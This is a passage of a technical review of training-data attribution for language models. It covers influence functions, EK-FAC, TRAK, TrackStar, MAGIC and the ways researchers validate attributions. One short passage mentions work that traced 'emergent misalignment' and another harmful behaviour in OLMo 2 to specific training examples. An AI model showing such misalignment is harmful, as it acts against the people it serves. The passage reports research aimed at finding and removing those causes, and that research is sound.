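The first column of results overstates how well a user could expect text search to work, because it gives the best of eleven searches for each model and form of question, and a user would not know in advance which one to choose. Nine of the eleven used embeddings. The other two used MinHash, which estimates how much of their wording two texts share, and they succeeded less than 1% of the time. A five-word answer and a 500-word article can share only a small part of their combined wording. These results therefore don't show how well OLMoTrace's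 exact-span matching would perform. The benchmark also did not include BM25 or influence functions.

SteerFuse combines embedding search with the model's own activations. It checks whether the activations produced by reading a document point towards the words of the answer. The trained scorer is a small network that learned to match answers with their sources. The team trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. The scorer was the best method on average, but training it requires many answers whose sources are known. The team had these because it had invented the articles, but an auditor of an ordinary model would not have them.

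On the altered questions, the scorer beat text search by 26.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 4.8 for Llama-3.2-1B. *DataDignity* suggests that larger models carry more recoverable information about their sources. However, the scorer itself did almost equally well on both models, at 51.1% and 49.2%. Most of the difference came from text search, which scored only 24.2% on the larger model compared with 44.4% on the smaller one.

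A correct result in this test only identifies an article that contains the answer. The models had trained on several versions of each article, and nobody retrained them without a particular version. *DataDignity* therefore describes a high rank as evidence for a human to review and warns against treating it as proof of cause.

### When a search is enough

A search is enough when the question is whether the training data contains a particular text, such as leaked test questions or a person's address. Exact search can find either, provided the wording has not changed. A match is also good evidence of copying when a model's answer reproduces a long, unusual passage.

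Searches can also find likely causes. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model generated the statement that its knowledge ended in August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples. Liu reports that Ai2 then removed material containing such dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. The examples plausibly caused the 13-billion-parameter model's error, because the date is specific and appears in both, but only retraining the model without them would confirm this.

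Researchers need a causal method when a decision depends on what would change without the text, such as how much to pay an author or which documents to delete to remove a behaviour. They also need one when the behaviour has no distinctive wording, as with flattery, or when thousands of documents match equally well. They can narrow the candidates with a search or an influence estimate, then test them by changing the training data. Ai2 described such a project in September 2026, in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual post-training examples and then tested targeted fixes.

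## Estimating influence from gradients

An influence function uses gradients of the finished model to estimate a document's effect without retraining. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and researchers began applying it to deep learning in 2017.

### Upweighting one example

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

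*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) begins by giving one training example, z, a little extra weight ε. Training would then minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), where J(θ) is the average loss over all N training examples, and the minimum would move to a new point, θ(ε). Setting ε = −1/N removes z by cancelling its share of the average.

The next step is to find how fast the minimum moves. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

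∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of J. It gives the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient, or slope, changes as the parameters move. With one parameter, H is a single number, which is large if the minimum lies in a narrow valley and small if the valley is wide and shallow. Extra weight on an example pushes the minimum to one side. The minimum moves until the slope balances the push, which happens sooner in a narrow valley than in a shallow one. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the push into the resulting shift in all the parameters at once.

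The last step converts this movement into a change in the output of interest, f, such as the log-probability of an answer. For a small movement, the change in f is the dot product of its gradient with the movement. Setting ε to −1/N gives

f(D without z) − f(D) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This is an estimate of the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed.

### A worked case with four numbers

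Take the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a model with one parameter, θ, that always guesses the number θ. If the loss is ½(x − θ)², the best guess is the mean, 4. Predicting the effect of removing 10 requires two quantities. The gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − 10, which is −6 at the optimum. The second derivative of each example's loss is 1, so the average, H, is also 1. The predicted movement is

(1/4) × (1/1) × (−6) = −1.5

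This puts the new optimum at 2.5, but the true one is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, which leaves 0.75, and −1.5 / 0.75 gives the correct movement of −2. The exact optimum for any weight is

θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε)

This is a curve, and the influence function follows its tangent at ε = 0. Adding data produces the same error in the other direction. Adding a second copy of 10 moves the optimum to 5.2, but the formula predicts 5.5.

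In this model, removing one of N examples moves the optimum N/(N − 1) times as far as predicted. The factor is 1.33 for four examples and 1.000001 for a million, so the error hardly matters for a single document in a large corpus. It does matter for large groups, because removing half of the examples moves the optimum twice as far as predicted, however large the dataset is.

Converting the movement into a change in an output can introduce a bigger error. Suppose the output is the loss on a new observation, 3. At θ = 4 this loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts a change of −1.5. That would make the loss −1, but this loss can't be negative. The actual loss doesn't change, because the old optimum of 4 and the new one of 2 are equally far from 3.

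### Why the assumptions fail for neural networks

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that there is only one, but neither is true of a language model. A large network has so many parameters that many settings fit the data equally well, and if the loss is completely flat in some direction, H has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. There the loss can curve downwards in some directions, so there is no nearby minimum for the formula to track. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the original formula as undefined under these conditions.

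In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining neural networks and found that they often disagreed. The agreement also depended on the network's width and depth, its training settings, and the test example. They concluded that influence estimates for deep networks are "fragile". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also reports that the original form performs poorly in practice.

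Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that the estimates disagree with retraining but dispute the conclusion. They divide the disagreement into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while an influence function starts from the trained ones.
- In practice, researchers add a damping term to make H invertible, and this holds the parameters close to their trained values.
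- If training stopped early, retraining also shows the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the removed example.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line, as in the four-number case.
- Software only approximates the multiplication by H⁻¹.

Bae and colleagues measured each part in models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. In the neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement. These three arise because influence functions and retraining measure different quantities, not because of calculation errors.

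The question that influence functions do answer in neural networks is how the finished model would change if it became worse at z while keeping its other predictions much the same. Bae and colleagues define this change as the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For the removal of z, it is the setting of θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ B(outputs of θ on xᵢ, outputs of θˢ on xᵢ) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) |θ − θˢ|²

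Here θˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped. B is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. For squared error, it is half the squared difference. The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. Training need not have converged, because θˢ is by construction the best setting when z keeps its normal weight.

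The corresponding influence formula replaces H with G + λI. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is a version of the Hessian computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters, and for the usual losses its curvature is never negative. Adding the damping strength λ to the curvature in every direction guarantees that G + λI has an inverse. It also shrinks the estimates. In the four-number case, λ = 1 would halve the predicted movement from −1.5 to −0.75.

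To test this account, Bae and colleagues removed 20 training examples, one at a time, from each of five small image classifiers. The influence estimates had a rank correlation of −0.08 to 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, and of 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF. The sample is small, but the gap was large in every network.

This defence of influence functions works for some purposes. Someone looking for mislabelled examples needs to find the ones that stand out, and Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF identifies them. An auditor who wants to know what a model would have done without seeing a document gets no direct answer. Grosse and colleagues, who use the PBRF as their standard of accuracy, expect it to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. Even if a small and a large model have similar influence scores, retraining them without the same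 document could have different effects.

Bae and colleagues report that the straight-line error also grows sharply as more examples are removed. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups and evaluates estimates against the full response, without the straight-line approximation.

### Storing the curvature: EK-FAC

For a model with a billion parameters, G has a billion billion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Earlier researchers avoided storing G by using an iterative method, which could need thousands of steps for each query. Influence estimates also require training gradients, and computing these for an entire corpus takes about as much work as pretraining, because the model has to process all the text again.

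Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reduced the first computational burden with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It treats each layer of the network separately. In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient for one token is the product of a list of M input values and a list of P output gradients. EK-FAC assumes that these lists vary independently, so it can replace the layer's part of G, which has (MP)² entries, with an M × M table and a P × P table. It then measures the curvature along M × P combined directions, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence.

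If M and P are both 4,096, the layer's part of G has about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 50 million, three times the number of parameters in the layer. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

EK-FAC stores only this summary of the curvature, so each search has to compute the training gradients again. To avoid repeating this for every query, Grosse and colleagues computed (G + λI)⁻¹∇f for each one, compressed it, and kept the result in memory. They could then score every passage against all the queries in one pass over the training text. They also tried using a word-matching search to narrow the candidates to 10,000 passages, but this would miss passages that influence the answer without sharing its words.

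Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, and they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. This was a fraction of the pretraining text, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages. Many of the answers they traced came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the gradients came from smaller pretrained models. They say they are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the full-sized model.

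On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare. They conclude that the answers they examined drew on many passages.

EK-FAC can also divide a score among the tokens of a passage, but the result is easy to misread. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the highlighted token in one influential passage was often the one before "George". The highlight appears one token early because the model updates its parameters at the position from which it predicts the next word.

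Developers have since run EK-FAC on a larger model, but with far less text. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the speed of their software by applying a compressed version of EK-FAC to a 110-billion-parameter Qwen model and 512 passages.

### Storing compressed gradients: TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar

Researchers who expect many queries can compute each training gradient once and store it. A full gradient has one entry per parameter, so they first shorten it by random projection, which multiplies it by a matrix of random numbers with far fewer rows than the gradient has entries. The dot product of two shortened gradients is close to that of the originals, provided the shortened gradients keep enough entries.

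TRAK (2023) shortens the whole gradient with one random projection. It stores the shortened gradient of every training example and a table of how the gradients' entries vary together, which it uses in place of the Hessian. It usually takes the gradient of a margin, the gap between the correct answer and its competitors, instead of the gradient of the loss.

Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on their 8-billion-parameter model. When each fact came with only 300 distracting sentences, TRAK often ranked a supporting sentence near the top, as in earlier work. When they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, it almost never did. They attribute this failure to TRAK correcting margin gradients per example instead of per token and not adjusting for gradients that are large for every query.

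LoGra reduces the memory and compute needed for the projection by using the same structure as EK-FAC. It shortens the list of inputs and the list of output gradients separately, before multiplying them. An ordinary random projection needs a table of about 69 billion entries to reduce the gradient of a 4,096-by-4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers. LoGra can produce a gradient of the same size by shortening each list to 64 numbers, because 64 × 64 is 4,096, and its two tables have about 524,000 entries in total. Its approximation is to use only random directions that have this product structure.

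Chang and colleagues tested LoGra on the same 8-billion-parameter model and 19.6 million sentences, and it worked far better than TRAK. Liu and colleagues ran LogIX, software from LoGra's developers, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they again used only 512 passages.

TrackStar is the method that Chang and colleagues used to search all 365 million passages of their model's pretraining text. It processes the gradient of each passage, and of each query, in four steps:

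1. It divides each entry by that entry's typical size during training, which the training software already records.
2. It uses random projection to shorten the gradient to 65,536 numbers.
3. It reduces the weight of directions that many gradients share. Chang and colleagues set this step to discount about 1,000 directions that mostly reflected the common wording of their test questions.
4. It scales the result to length 1.

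A passage's score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as the stored gradients got longer, but Chang and colleagues did not have the memory to lengthen them further.

Scaling the gradients to length 1 was essential. Without it, long and irrelevant passages often ranked highest because their gradients were large. With scaling, however, the score measures how specifically a passage affects the query, compared with its effect on the model in general, and no longer estimates the effect of removing the passage. TrackStar's scores can therefore rank passages, but adding them up does not give the effect of a group of passages.

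Some of the top results still made no sense. For the statement that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top-ranked passage was an advertisement for a gaming podcast. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages can get a high score from many weak similarities. They also suggest that models learn common facts, such as Munich being in Germany, early in training. By the end of training, the model predicts those facts so well that passages stating them produce almost no gradient, so a method that uses only the finished model may miss those passages.

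### Following the training run: TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC

Methods that look at earlier stages of training can find such passages. TracIn adds up the similarity between two gradients at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, and ηₜ is the learning rate at checkpoint t. The formula follows from the training rule, since one step on z changes the parameters by −ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ), which lowers the loss on query q by about ηₜ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ). TracIn stores the checkpoints and uses no Hessian. At large scale, researchers have mostly tested a single-checkpoint version. Chang and colleagues ran something close to it on their 8-billion-parameter model, and Liu and colleagues ran a plain gradient dot product on the 110-billion-parameter Qwen model.

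TracIn counts the immediate effect of each step and leaves out what happens afterwards. Later training can weaken or strengthen that effect. If z is left out of step t, the output at the end of training, step T, changes by about

ηₜ ∇f(θ_T) · (I − ηH)(I − ηH) … (I − ηH) ∇L(z, θₜ)

Each later training step multiplies an example's effect on the parameters by (I − ηH), where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that step. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the effect by 0.9, so 35% is left after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. In a direction with no curvature, the effect lasts until the end of training. This decay is one reason the order of the training text can matter.

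SOURCE, from 2024, approximates this long product by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the curvature and each example's gradient as constant within each segment. It therefore needs only a few checkpoints and one curvature estimate per segment. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SOURCE ran to completion on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 512 short passages, but scoring 64 queries took nearly eight hours on one processor. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it exceeded the one-terabyte disk limit.

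MAGIC (2025) calculates the product exactly. It gives every training example a weight of 1, trains the model, and works backwards through the whole run to find how the final output would respond to a small change in each example's weight. This requires the model's state at every step. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to avoid storing all of these states. The original algorithm saves very few and repeats parts of the training to recover the others. The paper's own version saves roughly the square root of the number of steps, or about 100 states for 10,000 steps, and repeats less of the training.

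Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning on 130 million tokens, most of them about biosecurity. To limit the computation, they used LoRA, which trains small added tables and leaves the original parameters fixed. They then removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retrained. The loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing 10% of tokens at random.

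In a test on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, MAGIC also predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, and far better than SOURCE, EK-FAC or TrackStar. MAGIC computes the slope exactly, but it still assumes that the effect follows a straight line, so in the four-number case it would also put the new optimum at 2.5. Its estimate also applies to one particular run, so it may differ from the average effect over many runs.

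### Sources of error in following a run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied how accurate these methods are and what makes them less accurate. They measured accuracy against a repeat of the same training run with one example left out of one step. They analysed SGD-influence, which uses the product formula above, and found three kinds of error.

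The first is a mismatch between the formula and the training procedure. SGD-influence assumes that each step is the learning rate times the gradient. Most language models use AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Leaving out an example also changes those averages, which affects later steps in ways that SGD-influence does not include. Deng and colleagues derived a corrected version, AdamW-influence. For GPT-2, it raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried.

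The second kind of error comes from the straight-line approximation. Each step adds a small error, and these errors accumulate over the rest of the run. They are larger at higher learning rates. For Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation of AdamW-influence fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the learning rate rose from 0.0000005 to 0.000006. In tests on small image classifiers, the ranking within each step was almost perfect at every learning rate for examples near the end of the run.

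The remaining error was minor. It comes from numerical effects such as rounding and small differences between runs on graphics processors, which also affect retraining.

Deng and colleagues conclude from this that, when choosing training data, developers should use a formula that matches the optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters. They also compare two ways of selecting data. A developer can finish a training run, score all the examples, and train again on the best ones, or score candidates during training by their estimated effect a few steps ahead and train only on the best of each batch. Looking a few steps ahead did at least as well as using the full run in all four of their settings.

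The best number of steps to look ahead depended on the learning rate. For a small image classifier, it was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. The researchers recommend tuning the two together, and note that scoring from a complete run can still be competitive when training is short or the learning rate is low. They also provide a formula that estimates which examples have the largest errors without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, though only in image classifiers.

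These experiments used models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and the language models were fine-tuned or briefly trained further. Influence is probably much harder to estimate over a full pretraining run. OLMo's larger version was pretrained with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, 50 times the highest rate in the Llama test, for nearly 600,000 steps, over which errors could build up. Learning rates are not strictly comparable between models, but the higher rate and the longer training both suggest larger errors.

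### Access, cost and software

All of these methods need the model's parameters and the text being scored, so an outsider can't apply them to a production model. The methods that track a training run also need checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final parameters. For those models, outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

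| Method | Access to the model | Main cost | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Final parameters | Fitting the curvature once, then a pass over the text for each batch of queries | Response of the finished model to reweighting an example (PBRF) |
| TRAK | Final parameters | One pass over the text and a store of shortened gradients | Approximate effect of an example on the margin |
| LoGra | Final parameters | As for TRAK, with a much cheaper projection | Approximate effect of an example on the loss, often rescaled for ranking |
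| TrackStar | Final parameters and optimiser records | One pass over the text and a very large store | Ranking by how specifically an example affects the query |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | One pass over the text per checkpoint | Sum of immediate effects, ignoring later training |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints and the learning rates | Estimating the curvature for each segment | Approximate effect of removal, including later training |
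| AdamW-influence | Full record of the run, including optimiser records | Working backwards through every step | Effect of leaving an example out of one step |
| MAGIC | Control of the whole training run | Repeating the run and working backwards through it for each query | Exact slope of the output for that run |

Two software libraries released in 2026 make most of these methods available. The research group EleutherAI released one of them, Bergson, in June, with the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. They suggest TrackStar or EK-FAC when there are many queries, because the stored gradients can be reused.

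Bergson can also attribute behaviour that has no single correct wording. A researcher samples several answers to a prompt, has another language model score how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and uses those scores to calculate the query gradient. Jaburi and colleagues used this method in 2025 to find training examples that caused emergent misalignment. Removing those examples reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes more.

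dattri-LLM followed in September. It collects gradients from an existing training program without changes to the program's training loop. Liu and colleagues report that it processes text 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library on average.

They also compared the methods on three language models, each trained for 16 steps, using one processor and fixed limits on memory and disk space. On GPT-2, both MAGIC and the full version of AdamW-influence were accurate and took about 20 minutes for 64 queries. Neither fitted in memory on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A less demanding version of AdamW-influence, which uses a random selection of gradient entries, ran on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model in under three minutes but was less accurate. On that hardware, the most accurate methods worked only for the smallest model, which is also the easiest to retrain.

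Speed is also a limit for large models. With four processors, dattri-LLM's EK-FAC scored 5.6 passages of 512 tokens per second on the 110-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the 160 billion tokens that Chang and colleagues searched would take about 1.8 years. The actual time would be somewhat shorter because the measured time includes fitting the curvature. A company could also divide the work among thousands of processors.

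## Checking whether an attribution is right

An attribution method returns a ranking even when the ranking is wrong. The easiest check is to read the top-ranked documents, but *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls this subjective and unreliable.

Better tests compare the ranking with something researchers can measure. The strongest test is to retrain the model without the named documents. The others, from stronger to weaker, are to predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data, to train the finished model briefly on the named documents, to make it unlearn them, and to check whether the method finds documents already known to be the source.

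### Retraining without the named documents

Researchers can test an attribution directly by removing the documents it names, retraining the model, and measuring how the model changes. Because training on less text always changes a model somewhat, they also retrain without a random set of documents of the same size, ideally on the same topics, and compare the two effects. MAGIC passed a test of this kind on biosecurity text.

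Repeating only the training stage that produced the behaviour takes less compute than repeating all of training. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* concerns a harmful behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 models when Ai2 trained them on comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer. For each attribution method, Goodfire removed the 30,000 comparisons that the method ranked highest, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and then repeated that stage from the preceding checkpoint.

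If removing the documents named by the attribution method affects the behaviour more than removing random ones, the group contributed to the behaviour. However, a few of the documents may account for the whole effect, and the method may have missed others that mattered just as much. If removing the named documents has no larger effect, they may still have contributed, because documents outside the group may state the same fact.

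### Predicting models trained on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced by Park and colleagues, tests many predictions, whereas removing one group tests only one. Researchers draw m random subsets of the training data, train models on each subset S, and record the output f(S) for the query. They also compute a predicted output g(S) by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in S, just as a linear datamodel adds up its weights.

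The LDS is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted outputs:

LDS = ρ( [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] )

If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Suppose four subsets give actual probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the predictions put the middle two in the wrong order. Then d is ±1 for those two subsets and 0 for the others, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Researchers usually report the average LDS over many queries.

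The software library *dattri* (2024) uses 50 models for its benchmarks, each trained on a random half of the data. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500. Jiao and colleagues consider this feasible only for smaller language models.

Chance differences between training runs lower the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show by how much. For an ordinary correlation, the relation is

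measured score = noise-free score / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. In their tests λ was 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With the customary five runs per subset, the measured score is therefore about 23% too low for the classifier and 4% too low for GPT-2. A method can look worse on one model than on another only because the first model's training is noisier.

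Vary and colleagues estimated λ from as few as two runs per subset and corrected for it, which reproduced the usual five-run score with a half to a fifth as many retrainings. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets. In one test, 32 subsets with this correction gave as accurate a score as 96 without it. Both changes reduce the computation needed to calculate the LDS for models the size of GPT-2, but even a fifth of several hundred pretraining runs is far too many for a model with billions of parameters.

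A high LDS does not show that the predicted effects are the right size, because the LDS depends only on their order. It also does not show that predictions about single documents are correct. In the earlier case of two documents that state the same fact, giving each a score of 0.4 produces an LDS of about 0.82 over the four possible subsets, even though removing either document alone has no effect.

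A low LDS can also be misleading, because the test adds up individual scores even when examples interact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a datamodel whose predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results of retraining. The correlation fell to 0.386 when the test used sums of the datamodel's individual scores instead.

### Training briefly on the named documents

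Chang and colleagues used a test they call tail-patch. They gave their finished model an extra training step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the target answer, averaged over the ten highest-ranked passages for each query.

In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the ones TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.90% on average. Those BM25 retrieved raised it by 0.41%, and those TRAK retrieved lowered it by 0.02%. Even sentences that the dataset labels as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

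Because the extra training step comes at the end, a passage that was decisive early in training can score close to zero. The test also favours gradient methods, because a gradient score is roughly a prediction of what one training step will do. A good result confirms that prediction, but does not show how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without the passage.

The test can still separate good gradient methods from bad ones. A plain gradient comparison's tail-patch result rose from 0.35% to 0.65% when gradients were scaled to length 1, which stops passages with large gradients from dominating. Chang and colleagues found this surprising, since passages with large gradients should have large effects. They conclude that the scaling mostly removes noise.

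### Unlearning the named documents

Unlearning also starts from the finished model, but tries to remove information from it. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind Riedl's account of social reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The researchers used TrackStar to score 5.68 million documents against four sets of multiple-choice questions, which covered social reasoning, science reasoning, knowledge of social science, and knowledge of technical subjects.

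For each of 24 topics, one copy of the model unlearned the documents with the highest scores for a question set, and another copy unlearned random documents from the same topic. The random documents control for the general damage from unlearning and for the loss of the topic itself. Repeating this with three random seeds gave 72 pairs per question set. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the high-scoring documents than from unlearning the random ones.

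| Question set | Median extra loss, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM (technical knowledge) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences (knowledge) | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The attribution clearly passed only for social reasoning. For science reasoning, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the ones TrackStar picked. One possible reason is that the researchers computed the questions' gradients on the instruction-following version of the model, but computed the documents' gradients and did the unlearning on the pretrained version.

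The social reasoning result supports a claim about kinds of text. Customer support text about literature had the highest average score for SocialIQA and scored well below average for both knowledge sets. According to Riedl's project page, unlearning cannot identify individual documents as causes. An unlearned model also differs from one that never saw the text, because unlearning trains the model to predict the documents badly and can damage anything else that uses the same parameters.

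The whole project took about 37,000 processor-hours, counting the scoring and the sorting of 1.1 billion documents by topic and format.

### Finding sentences with a known property

Researchers can also test whether a method finds training text that they know to be relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined this with retraining. They trained models of the GPT-2 type on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of English text, and studied four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. The procedure had three steps:

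1. They split the corpus into sentences with the property, such as reflexive pronouns, and sentences without it.
2. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. They then kept the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
3. They ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence on each remaining item, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

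The second step matters because a model may learn a pattern from text that doesn't contain it. For three of the patterns, filtering lowered the accuracy of the models trained on the most text to around chance or below. With 5.6 billion tokens, for example, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54% (guessing gives 50%). The exception was the use of quantifiers after "there", where filtering had a large effect only on models trained on little text. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences and that this pattern is easy to learn.

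Facts were much harder to isolate. The researchers considered only facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, occurred together at least ten times in the corpus. They removed every sentence with both names, and sentences with just one unless that name was very common. Accuracy still fell by only 3.7 points, from 18.8%. Only 52 facts passed the retraining check on the main corpus, and 261 passed it on a separate model trained on Wikipedia.

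To rank sentences, the researchers subtracted each sentence's influence on the incorrect version of a test item from its influence on the correct version:

contrast(z) = I(z, correct version) − I(z, incorrect version)

The two versions differ only in the property, so the subtraction should cancel the influence of the rest of the sentence. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the best of three influence methods and the models trained on the most text.

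| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
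| Facts, main corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Lower |

BM25 probably gets a perfect result on reflexives and poor results on facts because subtracting its scores for the two versions of a test item amounts to searching for the word that differs. For a reflexive item that word is "himself", and a sentence with "himself" nearly always has a reflexive pronoun. For the fact about Paris it is "France", and most sentences about France don't mention Paris.

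These percentages may understate how well the influence methods did, because many of the sentences without the full property contained part of it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, has no reflexive pronoun, but its pronoun agrees with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) that supports the importance of such text. For 15 grammatical patterns, Dai and colleagues removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, and accuracy fell more than when they removed a random set of the same size.

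The errors were more worrying for facts. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten results from K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, were sentences with only one of the two names, and only 19% were sentences with both. Fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the results, overlapping with the other two groups. The researchers blame the scaling of gradients to length 1, which gives a single name a large weight when the text is very short. The same scaling improved Chang and colleagues' tail-patch results, so a correction that helps in one test can cause errors in another.

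K-FAC was the best method on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was the best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Comparing influence on the correct version with influence on the incorrect one was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words that need a negation. For the other properties, ranking by influence on the correct version alone gave fairly similar results. An auditor often has only the model's answer and no incorrect version to compare it with, and so would do worse on the properties that need the comparison.

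The study shows that accuracy depends heavily on what a researcher looks for. The percentages may not carry over to other models, because each model in the study came from a single training run and all used one family of architectures.

### Planting invented facts

Facts in ordinary text come with many indirect clues, which makes an attribution method's errors hard to interpret. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, removed this difficulty with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model, on facts they had invented, so the model could have learned those facts only from the planted documents.

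In one task, the model learned new functions that always return the same value. In the other, it learned arbitrary rules, such as sending stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch. The researchers could change one feature of the training data at a time. For each fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that appeared in a method's top N. With 50 facts and no other documents, a random ranking would find 2% of them.

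On the function task, TRAK found about 90% of the sources when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods stayed below 35%. When the researchers added documents that copied the format of the test question but were about an irrelevant function, TRAK fell to almost zero even with one document per fact. On the rule task, no gradient method found more than 32% of the sources. BM25 did well on both tasks because the function names and rule words were distinctive.

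These results suggest caution in using attribution on ordinary pretraining text, where many documents may state the same fact in different words. Changing the number of facts had much less effect.

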